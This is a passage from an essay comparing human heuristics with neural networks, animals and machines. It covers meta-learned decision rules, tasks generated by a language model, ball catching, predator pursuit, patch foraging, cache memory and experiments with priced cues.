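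The support for weighted sums comes from the version with two cues. Binz and colleagues first used four, but only 14 of the 23 participants in that version did better than chance. Four unfamiliar cues with no hints may be too many to learn about in ten trials. A network without a complexity penalty does not have this difficulty, so a person and a program would behave very differently in the same environment.

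People improved within each task but not from one task to the next, which suggests that they already had their strategies before the experiments. Binz and colleagues leave open whether those strategies came from evolution or experience. The experiments show that people and the constrained networks arrived at similar strategies, but not that they acquired them in the same way.

### Tasks written by a language model

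*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, by Akshay Jagadish and colleagues, replaces the artificial tasks with more natural ones and drops the cost. The researchers call their method ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). For paired comparisons it works as follows:

1. A language model, Anthropic's Claude 2 from 2023, names four features and a quantity they help to predict. Test scores, for example, might depend on study time and IQ.
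2. The language model writes a table of plausible numbers for these features and the quantity.
3. The researchers draw pairs of rows from the table, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learns to predict which row is higher on the quantity.

The researchers made three sets of about 7,000 tasks. For one set they told Claude to list the features in order of how well they predict the quantity, for another they told it to make higher values predict higher values, and for the third they gave no such instruction. They trained a separate network on each set and tested all three on the artificial tasks from the alien experiments. These are the average Gini coefficients on the tenth trial, with the researchers' interpretation:

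| Training tasks | Gini coefficient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Features ranked | 0.34 | One-reason rule |
| Directions positive | 0.07 | Tallying |
| No instruction | 0.18 | Weighted sum |

If these labels are right, a network rewarded only for accuracy can arrive at the same heuristics as people. That would contradict the result with β = 0.

### How many cues does the network use?

The label "tallying" fits well because a coefficient of 0.07 corresponds to weights such as 10, 9, 8 and 7, which lead to nearly the same choices as equal weights.

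A coefficient of 0.34 is too low for the label "one-reason rule". It corresponds to weights such as 6, 3, 2 and 1, where the last three cues together count as much as the first. The highest possible coefficient with four cues is 0.75, and the networks with a cost came close to it.

A learner can get almost as high a coefficient without any tendency to rely on one cue. Imagine that it knows the directions and the ranking but nothing else, and gives each cue the average weight for its rank: 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. Its Gini coefficient is exactly

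$$\tfrac{3}{4}\big(\sqrt{2} - 1\big) \approx 0.31.$$

This learner adds up all four cues. If one option leads on the first cue and the other leads by the same amount on each of the lower three, the lower three together outweigh the first by 1.73 to 1.46. A learner given all the true weights would average about 0.32. ERMI's 0.34 has a standard error of 0.06, so it cannot be distinguished from either learner's average.

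An average can hide differences between tasks. A network that used one cue in 45% of tasks and tallied in the rest would also average 0.34. The researchers could test for this by changing the values of the lower cues and seeing how often the network's choice changed.

The training tasks gave the network little reason to rely on the first feature alone. Claude was told to rank the features, but the first one was the strongest predictor in only 52% of the tasks, compared with 44% without the instruction and 25% by chance. The instruction about direction worked better, with 92% of features pointing the right way, compared with 79% without it.

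The two studies' results are more alike than their descriptions of them. Jagadish and colleagues also trained a network on artificial tasks without a penalty, much like the β = 0 networks of Binz and colleagues, and found a pattern similar to ERMI's, which they describe as using the same heuristics as people. Binz and colleagues saw the weights lean towards a heuristic and then move away from it. In both studies, knowing the ranking makes an accurate network weight cues less equally, but there is no good evidence that it makes the network ignore all but one.

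ERMI's fit to human choices is also inconclusive. On a measure that estimates how common each strategy is among participants, ERMI scored 0.73 for the alien experiment with two cues and no hints, and 0.63 for the four-cue version. It scored higher than the top cue alone, tallying, an ordinary neural network and the network trained on artificial tasks. But these were the two experiments in which people were given neither the ranking nor the directions of the cues, so they had little reason to use a heuristic. In the four-cue experiment, many of them performed barely above chance. The comparison also left out the networks with a penalty, which had previously described people best.

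### Human text in the training tasks

Claude learned from text that people wrote, so its tasks may already contain human habits of thought. A network trained on them could then resemble people without having learned anything from the world. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may reflect limits on human thinking.

Some of the overlap is harmless. The argument about AI depends on people and machines facing the same environment, and a system that deals with human affairs will encounter the quantities and cues that people care about. A table relating study time to test scores is a reasonable example of such an environment even if a language model wrote it. The researchers also asked for true values of the quantity being predicted rather than a person's predictions.

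The tables would be a problem if they reflected what people believe about study time and test scores instead of how the two are related. People who think in terms of a few important causes may write texts in which a few causes explain everything. They may also mention the most important factor first, which would explain why Claude did so in 44% of tasks without an instruction. A network trained on such tables would learn to favour the first cue because of how people write.

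The researchers compared their generated tasks with real data for two other kinds of problem, learning a curve and learning categories, and found broadly similar statistics. For paired comparisons, they only compared the three sets of generated tasks with one another. The 20 data sets on which take-the-best once beat regression would make a good benchmark for these tasks, since they describe real cities, schools and houses.

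The choice of language model also matters, because models trained on similar human text can generate quite different environments. In early trials, GPT-4 tended to produce simple, uniform tasks with statistics close to those of artificial ones. The researchers chose Claude 2 partly because its tasks were more varied.

ERMI's resemblance to people can't be a direct copy of how Claude behaves. In a classic experiment, people learn to sort shapes into categories, and in one version the category depends on a combination of two properties, such as colour and shape. In that version, people made errors on 6% of trials, ERMI on 9%, and a network trained on artificial tasks without such combinations on 41%. Claude 2 did not have difficulty with the same versions as people. ERMI's resemblance to people could still come from the content of the tasks it was trained on.

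### What the cost of complexity represents

Whether AI systems would share human heuristics depends on what β stands for. Binz and colleagues treat it as a penalty on storage. If so, large AI systems have little need to save storage, because a network with billions of parameters can easily store one that needs 52,000. Developers do limit storage when they shrink a model to run on a phone, but usually after the model has learned its task.

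An earlier study suggests a second reading. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, used the same kind of cost in a network that chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, like two slot machines. They point out that raising β has the same effect as assuming less experience. A Bayesian learner that has seen N tasks minimises roughly N times its average error plus the description length. Dividing by N gives the formula for bounded meta-learned inference, with

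$$\beta = \frac{1}{N}.$$

A network with β = 0.01 thus behaves like a learner that has seen about 100 tasks and otherwise relies on a bias toward simple networks. On this reading, the one-reason rule in the ranking environment is a sensible precaution against overfitting. Defending heuristics for their accuracy leads to the same formula as defending them for the effort they save.

The 2019 study fitted a separate level of experience to each of 44 people. Twenty were closest to a network with an assumed 4,096 data points, nine to one with 512, nine to one with 1,024, and six to one with 8,192. Differences in experience could partly explain why people in the same environment use different strategies. But most adults have made far more than 100 comparisons, so inexperience alone can't easily explain why so many relied on the top cue. On this reading, an AI system trained on millions of relevant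 tasks would have a β close to zero and should use weighted sums in environments like these.

### A simple network inside a larger system

A heuristic can also form one part of a system that makes its final choices in another way. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent from two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One proposes an action, and the other can override it. The agent learns from reward, and training maximises

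$$E_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\big].$$

$R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ the behaviour that the first network proposes and $\pi$ the agent's actual behaviour. $L(\pi_0)$ is the description length of the first network, so only that network is penalised for complexity. $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the proposal, so every override is also penalised. The first network therefore takes over frequent, simple behaviour, and the second overrides it when the reward justifies the penalty.

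Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent on the alien task with a known ranking. With the usual penalties, it relied on one cue, as most participants had. When the researchers lowered the penalty for overrides, the agent's choices depended on several cues, but the first network still output the one-cue choice. The two networks' outputs differed most when the agent went against the heuristic.

This resembles an earlier finding that people use one-reason rules less when they lose more by ignoring cues. The evidence is only qualitative, because the researchers compared patterns and didn't fit the model to individual choices. They also chose the size of the penalties, and an AI developer who chose different penalties would get a different mixture of heuristics and weighted sums from the same environment.

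The agent makes it harder to say whether a machine "has" a human heuristic. Once overrides carried little penalty, its choices looked like the result of a weighted sum, but a one-reason rule inside it was still active and influencing its behavior. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that, in simulated navigation and running, the penalties helped an agent learn new tasks faster after training on related ones. A developer might therefore want a penalty on complexity even if storage were not a constraint.

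### Heuristics with unlimited computation

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that a heuristic can be optimal even without a penalty on storage or computation. The paper uses active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing uncertainty about the world, to study deciders who are unsure how reliable their own information is. If they are only slightly unsure of its reliability, full Bayesian inference is best, as it was for the networks with β = 0. If they are very unsure, the paper argues, further inference does more harm than good, and a simple rule is optimal even with unlimited computation.

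Binz and colleagues kept the amount of noise the same in all their tasks, so their networks could learn how reliable the feedback was, and their result doesn't test the new theory. But a Bayesian learner can also have a prior over the amount of noise, an objection that *Free Energy Heuristics* discusses. If that prior is right, more free information still can't hurt on average, so the theory's conclusion depends on the extra penalty it assigns to inference under this kind of uncertainty. Researchers could test this by varying the noise from task to task and training a network with β = 0. If accuracy alone favours heuristics when reliability is uncertain, the Gini coefficient in the ranking environment should stay near 0.75, even on the tenth trial.

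## Catching, foraging and memory: the same rules in animals and machines

Animals had to catch moving targets, find food and remember things long before anyone built machines to do so. These tasks are a broader test of the argument than paired comparisons because they involve flies, fish, birds and missiles as well as people and neural networks. For each task, we can ask whether these animals and machines make the same choices, use the same information and follow the same steps.

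### Running to catch a ball

A baseball fielder chasing a high ball has a few seconds to reach the place where it will land. Calculating that place requires the ball's initial speed and angle, its mass and the air friction, and the result still ignores wind and spin. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, argues that players use the gaze heuristic instead. Once the ball is high in the air, the player watches it, starts running and adjusts speed to keep a constant angle of gaze, which is the angle between the ground and the line from eye to ball. Earlier in the flight, the player runs so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate.

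The physicist Seville Chapman showed in 1968 why the second version works. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball stays in the air for $T$ seconds. Its height after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac{g}{2}t(T-t)$, where $g$ is 9.81. A fielder starts at a distance $L$ from the batter and runs at the constant speed that leads to the landing point at exactly time $T$. The distance along the ground between ball and fielder then shrinks steadily from $L$ to zero, so it equals $L(T-t)/T$. Dividing the height by this distance gives the tangent of the angle of gaze:

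$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)}{L\,(T-t)/T} = \frac{gT}{2L}\,t.$$

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. For example, suppose a ball stays in the air for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres from the batter. These are the tangents that three fielders would see:

| Fielder | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 80 m and runs in at 5 m per second | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
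| Stands still at 80 m | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Stands still at 50 m | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

The tangent rises more and more slowly for the second fielder, because the ball will land in front of them, and faster and faster for the third, because it will land behind them. Both can correct their speed without knowing where the ball will land.

But the first row would look the same for a fielder who had calculated the landing point and run there at a steady 5 metres per second. Anyone who runs at constant speed and arrives on time sees the tangent rise steadily, so this pattern alone doesn't show what information the fielder used.

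Gigerenzer compares a player who uses the gaze heuristic with one who predicts the landing point, runs straight there at full speed and waits. Experiments have favoured the heuristic. Skilled players adjust their speed to the angle of gaze, sometimes run in a slight arc and catch the ball while still running. They are also poor at judging where a ball will land. The findings about how players run count only against a crude kind of prediction. In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) point out that a player who predicts the landing point doesn't need to run there at full speed, and is safer not doing so in case the ball changes course.

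The heuristic also doesn't explain everything fielders can do. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people don't use Chapman's rule to judge whether they can reach a ball. The physicist Peter Brancazio observed that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait for it there, which they could not do by watching an angle.

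### Steering towards prey

Sailors learn a related rule for avoiding collisions. If another boat gets closer while its compass direction from them stays the same, the two will collide unless one changes course. A predator can use the same geometry to catch its prey by moving so that the direction to the prey stays constant as the distance shrinks.

Homing missiles do this with a rule that engineers call proportional navigation:

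$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = N\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the missile's direction of flight, $\lambda$ is the direction from the missile to its target, and $N$ is the gain. Both directions are measured from a fixed direction such as north. With a gain of 3, the missile turns by 6 degrees per second when the direction to the target changes by 2 degrees per second. It stops turning when the direction to the target stops changing, and is then on a collision course with any target that keeps its speed and direction. The missile doesn't need to estimate the target's distance or speed. With a gain of 1, a missile that starts pointing at its target keeps pointing at it and ends up chasing it from behind.

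Hamlin's *The Gaze Heuristic* (2017) calls the gaze heuristic the only known technique that predators use to intercept prey. The flights of several very different animals fit proportional navigation. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) found that it explains the flights of robber flies, which see their prey against open sky, and killer flies, which hunt at closer range against cluttered backgrounds. Peregrine falcons follow it too. *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (Brighton, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) recorded captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights after a robotic target. Their flights also fitted the law, but with a significantly lower gain than peregrines', so they turned more slowly and took a longer path. The gyrfalcons apparently didn't need hunting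 practice to acquire the rule.

Hawks are an exception. Brighton and Taylor (2019), in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit*, filmed five Harris's hawks on 50 chases after a lure that zigzagged along the ground. The rule that described them best was

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = 0.7\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt} - 1.2\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the hawk's flight direction and the direction to the lure, and the hawk responds to what it saw 0.09 seconds earlier. The second term turns the hawk towards the lure's current position. This rule reproduced the flights with a median error of 0.34 metres. Proportional navigation alone had an error of 0.51 metres, even though the researchers fitted its numbers separately to every flight.

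Gigerenzer cites studies with head-mounted cameras as evidence that hawks keep the angle to their prey constant and fly straight at it only when it stands still. But Brighton and Taylor found that their hawks flew almost straight at a moving lure. They suggest that this suits birds that hunt agile prey among obstacles, because aiming for a future meeting point works badly when the prey keeps changing direction. Hawks and falcons hunt in different surroundings and steer differently, which supports the ecological argument better than it supports a universal rule.

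A rule can also fit a flight path without being the one the animal follows. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* analysed the flight paths of hawks attacking swarms of bats. When the analysis assumed that each hawk was following the bat it tried to catch, proportional navigation fitted the paths better than direct pursuit did. But further tests found no sign that the bat's movements affected the hawk's steering. The hawks seem to have aimed at a fixed point in the swarm.

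In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) gave trout a harder test. They projected a moving dot above the fish and made it swerve just before the fish reached it. The trout came within 1.5 centimetres of the dot in about 92% of 112 trials. Simulated fish using proportional navigation could not match this at any gain, because fish react to what they saw 42 milliseconds earlier. They responded too slowly to the swerve when the gain was low and overcorrected when it was high. Simulated fish did match the trout's success when they estimated how far they and the target had moved during the delay, and turned towards the target's estimated current position.

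Martin and colleagues note that most earlier studies used smoothly moving targets, for which a predator that forecasts and one that reacts to old information take nearly the same path. Those studies therefore could not show which strategy a predator used. The trout's forecast covers only a fraction of a second, far less than a fielder would need to predict a landing point. *The predictive outfielder* similarly argues that the rules for catching balls leave out the short-term prediction a player needs to cope with delays in planning movements.

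### What an optimal catcher does

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, approached catching from the other side. They used optimal control, a branch of mathematics that looks for the actions with the lowest total cost, and checked whether the result looked like a heuristic. Their simulated catcher sees a ball less clearly when it is away from the centre of its gaze, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each moment it does the following:

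1. It estimates the ball's position and speed, along with how uncertain the estimate is.
2. It predicts the rest of the flight and plans movements that make a catch likely at little effort.
3. It carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

In one test the researchers copied an earlier experiment with people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. The simulated catcher behaved as all four main catching heuristics predict, even when the researchers doubled the distances. The tangent of its gaze angle rose steadily, and its sideways angle to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees.

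The catcher moves like someone using the gaze heuristic, but it uses far more information and follows different steps. Belousov and colleagues conclude that apparent rules of thumb are really the optimal solution to a complicated problem. Their result shows that the heuristic and the optimal solution produce the same movements in this situation, but not how people choose those movements. A defender of heuristics could equally say that watching one or two angles works as well here as a full calculation.

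None of the heuristics described the simulated catcher's path when the ball flew so far over its head that running backwards was too slow. The catcher then turned away, ran forwards and looked for the ball again near the end. How often it looked back depended on noise and delay. It simply ran to the predicted point if its predictions were reliable and its reactions were slow compared with the length of the flight, but it turned to look at the ball several times if its predictions were unreliable.

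Höfer and colleagues compared the two approaches in computer simulations. Some controllers estimated the ball's position and speed to predict its landing point, while others used only the gaze angle and how it changed. Both types caught the ball under ideal conditions. When the predicting controllers had the wrong model of air resistance, they predicted the wrong landing point. The controllers that used angles coped well with air resistance but did worse with heavy random noise, which a predicting controller can filter out using its model. The researchers say that only real experiments can settle whether modelling errors or noise matter more in a game, but nobody had built a robot that could catch balls thrown over such distances.

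They then tested whether a learner would find the angle rule by itself. The learner had to turn images from a simulated camera, each a single row of 18 pixels, into running commands. Its reward depended only on how close it came to the ball. The program tried many random variations of the learner's control rule, kept the better ones and moved on to harder throws as it improved.

The best learned rule missed by an average of 3 centimetres. It gave the same command as a handwritten angle rule 89% of the time, and the two rules had nearly the same weights for the part of the image where the ball appeared. This is much stronger evidence than a similar running path would be, because the researchers could inspect the rule itself.

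However, the learner found the human rule under conditions that favoured it. Höfer and colleagues allowed only rules that add up weighted pixels and stay the same throughout the flight, which excludes the human rule's main competitor, controllers that predict a landing point. Of the nine kinds of input they gave the learner, only two led to misses of less than half a metre. Both included how the image was changing, now and at an earlier time, which a player needs to tell whether the ball's rise is speeding up. There was also air resistance but no random noise, and the angle rule does best in those conditions.

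Two learners that both succeed may still take a long time to become alike. In *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analysed an agent that learns by trial and error to meet a target at a fixed time. If the agent is penalised only for effort, the best path is a straight line towards the target's final position. If it is also penalised for being far from the target along the way, the best path stays close to the target throughout. The target's movement can be the same in both cases, so the environment alone doesn't determine which path is best.

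Vastola and Rajan also solved the equations for how the agent learns. It learns to reach the target well before it learns the best way there, and small errors in its movements disappear only after an enormous number of attempts. Two such agents could therefore both be catching the target while still taking visibly different paths. (Their agent plans all its movements in advance, so the model doesn't cover corrections made during a chase.)

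### When to leave a patch

A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more and more slowly, but flying to a fresh bush takes time. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the bird should leave when the rate at which it finds berries falls to the average rate for the habitat, counting travel time.

If a forager collects $G(t)$ by staying for time $t$, and travel takes time $\tau$, its average yield is $G(t)/(t+\tau)$. This is highest when

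$$G'(t) = \frac{G(t)}{t+\tau}.$$

The left side is the current yield of the patch and the right side is the average. Suppose a patch yields $\tfrac{1}{30}e^{-0.01t}$ after $t$ steps and the next one is 50 steps away. These are the yields per step, in thousandths:

| Steps in the patch | Current yield | Average yield, with travel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.3 | 12.2 |
| 86 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 150 | 7.4 | 12.9 |

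After 40 steps the patch still yields more than the habitat's average, so the forager should stay. The best time to leave is after 86 steps. If travel took 100 steps, the average yield would be lower and the forager should stay for 115 steps. It can follow the theorem without solving any equations, by comparing its current yield with a running average of its past yields.

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained neural-network agents on a task with this yield formula. Each agent moved around a simulated field with two patches, and each patch refilled when the agent entered the other. The agents were not given the theorem and learned only from reward, over 120 million steps.

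Like birds and other animals, the agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, by about 10 steps for each extra metre. On average, they stayed 15.8 steps too long. The researchers had trained the agents to value later rewards less than immediate ones, which makes a long trip to a fresh patch less attractive. When the researchers allowed for this, the average difference from the best leaving time was 0.9 steps, too small to distinguish from zero.

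The agents left slightly too early in some environments and too late in others, which the average does not show. The test was also lenient in one respect, because Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time from the average reward each agent actually earned. An agent that took a slow route between patches earned a lower average reward, so its "best" leaving time was later.

The evidence from people and other animals is similar. In some studies, mushroom pickers, rodents, birds, fish and bees left patches at about the predicted time, but in many others animals stayed too long. People doing foraging tasks on a computer also usually stay too long, apparently in part because they value later rewards less. Mushroom pickers outdoors don't tend to stay too long, so the agents' errors resemble people's behaviour in a laboratory more than in a forest.

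The agents could see the current yield directly because each patch changed colour from white to black as it ran out. Animals often have a similar sign, such as the number of apples left on a tree, but many have to estimate the yield from what they find. The researchers thus gave the agents, from the start, information like that which animals often have, but the agents had to learn how low the yield should fall before they left.

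Wispinski and colleagues also examined how an agent comes to leave a patch. Earlier recordings from monkeys had shown that activity in some brain cells builds up while the animal is in a patch and reaches a threshold when it leaves. Activity in some units of the agent's network built up in a similar way, and it rose faster before early departures. When patches were further apart, the activity in monkeys rose more slowly and had further to rise. In the agent, it had further to rise but did not rise more slowly. Both changes delay leaving, so the monkeys and the agent reached similar behaviour by partly different means. The match also comes from only some of the 256 units in the network's memory layer.

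### What to keep in memory

Human and computer memory both need to keep available what will be useful later. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, proposed that human forgetting is adapted to this need. People recall something more easily if they have encountered it recently or often, and the pattern of those encounters also matters. They examined *New York Times* text, parents' speech to children and email, and found that the chance of needing a piece of information depends on the recency, frequency and pattern of its past use in the same way that human recall does.

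Computers use a simple version of this idea to manage a cache, a small, fast memory. When the cache is full, the computer has to discard something to make room for new data, and a common rule is to discard the item used least recently. If the chance of needing an item always falls with the time since its last use, this rule keeps the items the computer is most likely to need next. It relies on recency alone, like the rule that predicts this week's flu from last week's.

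The rule fails where that condition doesn't hold. Suppose a program uses items A, B, C and D in a loop, and the cache has room for three. To make room for D, the rule discards A, which the program needs next. It then discards B to make room for A, and so on, so the cache never contains the next item the program needs. If the rule discarded the most recently used item instead, the cache would contain the needed item two times out of three.

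Human memory also uses more information than this rule. Suppose each past use adds $1/\sqrt{t}$ to how easily a name comes to mind, where $t$ is the number of days since that use. A name someone used every day for a month, most recently three days ago, scores 8.2. A name they used only once, yesterday, scores 1. The cache rule would discard the first name before the second. Some caches also count how often the computer uses each item, which brings them closer to human memory.

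Forgetting can also be harder to reverse for a person than for a computer. A computer that discards an item from its cache can usually fetch another copy from slower storage, but a person who can't recall a name may have no other copy.

People produced the text and speech that Anderson and Schooler studied, so part of the match between human memory and the environment could come from memory shaping the environment. A journalist, for example, is more likely to write about events that are still easy to remember. Training tasks written by a language model raised the same difficulty. A cache that serves many users has a similar environment, because people tend to ask for things they have recently seen or heard about.

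### Copying, common descent and shared limits

Machines might resemble animals because their designers copied the rule. According to Hamlin's history, which Gigerenzer retells, British controllers at the start of the Second World War used radar to guide fighters towards enemy bombers but intercepted too few of them. More elaborate calculations didn't help. Then an air force commander showed that he could do better by eye, and a committee under Henry Tizard turned his approach into a method in which the fighter keeps a fixed angle to the bomber. After the war, American engineers combined the method with German missile technology in the Sidewinder.

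If this account is right, the missile's rule came from a person's skill at judging movement, so the missile doesn't show that a machine would find the rule by itself. German controllers had better radar in several respects and just as much reason to intercept bombers, but they kept sending fighters straight towards the enemy's current position and apparently never found the rule during the war. A strong incentive was therefore not enough, although Gigerenzer and Gray (2017) write that animals and humans tend to find such solutions, "some faster and some not so fast".

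Robot designers have copied people more directly. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes a simulated ball-catching robot that learned to act on as little information as possible, an idea inspired by the gaze heuristic. Copying is less likely to explain caches, because computer designers were discarding the least recently used item in the 1960s, long before Anderson and Schooler's study. Copying also can't easily explain the foraging agents, which learned from reward when to leave.

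Common descent could explain some of the similarities among animals. Hawks and falcons separated over 60 million years ago, and Brighton and Taylor think they may have inherited their guidance systems from the same predatory ancestor. *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* found that pigeons steering through gaps follow the same law as hunting falcons, so birds may share a general way of steering that some of them use for hunting. Descent is a poor explanation for the similarity between flies and falcons, because their last common ancestor could not fly. They probably acquired proportional navigation separately, so they are the best evidence among these animals that the task favours the rule.

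Similar limits could also lead animals to similar rules. Nervous systems take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to turn what an animal sees into movement. With this delay, a pursuer that turns too sharply after its target swings from side to side, so animals have to respond gently or forecast the target's movement. A machine with faster sensors and motors could respond more sharply without losing control. Belousov and colleagues' catcher resembled a human fielder partly because they gave it blurred side vision and made it slow at running backwards. A robot with cameras all round could watch the ball while running at full speed.

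Most real ball-catching robots predict where the ball will go. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) lists many that calculate a catching point and plan a movement towards it. Höfer and colleagues note that these robots work indoors over short distances, where air resistance matters little. Predictions are reliable there, and the robot has little time to correct a mistake. Belousov and colleagues' simulated catcher also relied on prediction in such conditions.

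## What information costs people and AI systems

A person or program that stops after one cue saves the time, money or effort of looking up the others. The saving is large for a doctor who has to order a test for each cue, and close to zero for a program that already has all the cues in memory. The argument about AI assumes that people use simple rules and that AI systems face the same environment as people, and both premises depend on how much time, money or effort it takes to get each cue.

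### When another cue is worth its price

Suppose three cues discriminate between options A and B, with validities of .8, .7 and .7. Their errors are independent, and A and B were equally likely to be higher at the start. The first cue favours A, so choosing A now is right 80% of the time. The second cue can't change the choice by itself, because A remains more likely even if that cue favours B (.8 × .3 = .24 for A against .2 × .7 = .14 for B). If the third cue also favours B, B becomes more likely (.2 × .7 × .7 = .098 for B against .8 × .3 × .3 = .072 for A).

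Looking further therefore raises accuracy by .098 − .072 = .026, from 80% to 82.6%. The decider has to pay for the second cue every time, but needs the third only when the second favours B, which happens in 38% of cases. That makes 1.38 extra lookups on average, and they are worth buying if the price of each is below

$$\frac{0.026}{1.38} \approx 0.019$$

of the value of a correct choice. If being right is worth $10, the decider should stop at one cue when a cue costs 20 cents and continue when it costs 15 cents.

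The same calculation applies to people and programs. If a person and a program have the same cues and stakes, and need the same time and money to get each cue, they should stop looking up cues at the same point. But if each cue costs the program a hundredth of a cent and takes the person five minutes, the program should use all three cues, while the person may do better with one.

### Experiments with priced cues

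*Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews experiments in which people choose between shares in invented companies. Each company has four yes-or-no cues, such as whether its turnover has grown. The cues are hidden on a computer screen, and participants pay to uncover each one, so the researchers can see what people look up as well as what they choose.

In one of Bröder's studies, the choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best when cues were expensive, a higher share than when cues were cheap. However, participants could buy the cues only in order of validity, so the experiment imposed the search order that take-the-best uses. High prices may also have discouraged people from buying cues that were worth the money.

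To rule out the possibility that people simply disliked paying for cues, Bröder and colleagues kept the price of cues constant and varied how much the extra cues improved people's earnings. Across 11 conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with how much it could earn them relative to a weighted sum, with a correlation of .83. People therefore responded to the value of the information, not only its price. Still, a sizeable share in every condition used the less profitable rule.

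In 2003, Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks found less support for take-the-best. They charged high prices for cues and created other conditions that favoured one-reason rules, but few participants followed take-the-best in every respect. In one experiment, 38% kept paying for a useless cue. Bröder and Newell suggest that people feel safer with all the information and have to learn that they can ignore some of it.

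When people could choose which cues to buy, they also searched in a different order from take-the-best. With practice, they came to prefer cues that were valid and also discriminated often. This makes sense if each lookup costs money. A buyer who started with the national capital cue for German cities, which rarely discriminates, would usually waste the first payment.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) watched people learn which rule to use. Participants initially preferred weighted sums. Those in an environment that suited take-the-best slowly moved towards it, while those in an environment that rewarded using several cues settled on a weighted sum. Because the study followed the same people over time, it is better evidence than the comparison of burglars and students that learners find the rule that fits their environment. But Binz and colleagues report that when Benjamin Scheibehenne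 and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013, a mixture of take-the-best and a weighted sum described people in the first environment better. These participants had moved towards take-the-best without fully adopting it.

Binz and colleagues' review also describes a study by Anja Dieckmann and Rieskamp in which people used take-the-best more when the cues overlapped heavily. A single cue does relatively well under those conditions.

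People are slower to adapt when an environment changes. In one experiment, Bröder and Schiffer changed which rule paid better after 80 choices. Most participants kept using the rule they were used to, and a hint about the change made little difference.

### Cues on a screen and cues in memory

Recalling a cue can also take effort. In another set of experiments, participants memorised details about the suspects in an invented crime, such as their clothing. They then learned what witnesses had reported and judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Bröder and Schiffer classed 72% of participants as take-the-best users when a second task put a high load on their working memory, and 56% without that load.

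A second task had the opposite effect when the cues were visible on a screen. Half of the participants had to count how often the number nine appeared in a stream of digits while choosing shares. Only 26% of them used take-the-best, compared with 60% of the others.

| Where the cues were | Take-the-best users without a second task | Take-the-best users with a second task |
|---|---|---|
| In memory | 56% | 72% |
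| On the screen | 60% | 26% |

If adding up cues were hard work, the distraction of counting nines should have pushed people towards take-the-best. Bröder and Newell think the difficult part was working out that take-the-best paid slightly better in this game, and that distracted participants kept using all the cues because they hadn't discovered this. In similar games, people who used take-the-best scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than those who didn't, which also suggests that choosing the rule takes more thought than applying it.

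When people have to recall cues from memory, a second task makes each cue harder to retrieve. Response times support this explanation, because people classed as take-the-best users took longer when they had to go through more cues to find one that distinguished between the options. *Factors influencing strategy choice in memory-based multi-attribute decisions*, a project report from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, describes people who used less valid cues only when those cues were easy to recall, for instance because they were striking.

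People can combine cues very quickly when the cues are visible. In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing* (2008), Glöckner and Betsch suspected that earlier studies had found people using one-reason rules under time pressure because the studies' software hid the cues and slowed the search. When they displayed all the cues, people could calculate weighted sums extremely quickly. In *Fast and effective* (2018), a study of weighted averages, 59% of participants used a weighted sum and 29% used take-the-best. Those who used the weighted sum were more accurate and no slower.

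There are exceptions. In a 2007 study by Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky, participants gave more than half of the total weight to one cue although all the information was free. Many people who knew the cue ranking in the alien experiments also relied on the top cue. Most of the screen experiments that Bröder and Newell review used at most six cues, nearly all with two values, so combining a larger number of more complicated cues might still be hard.

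People mostly use one-reason rules when they have to spend money or time to get information, or make an effort to recall it. They more often use something like a weighted sum when cues are free and visible.

Difficulty adding up a few numbers doesn't seem to be why people rely on one cue, so a computer's better arithmetic is not in itself a reason to expect it to behave differently. The important difference is how it gets the information. A company that charges for each fact can charge a program as well as a person. But a person has to make an effort to remember a suspect's clothing, while a program with the details in a file does not. Limits also differ among people. Older adults tended to use simpler strategies in some of the studies that Binz and colleagues review, and people under emotional stress looked up less information.

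Two learners who see the same options and cues could also adopt different rules if they receive different kinds of feedback. Persson and Rieskamp had people learn cues and later recall them. Most used take-the-best if the feedback showed only which option was better, but most used a weighted sum if it gave the actual criterion values.

### Simon's hungry organism

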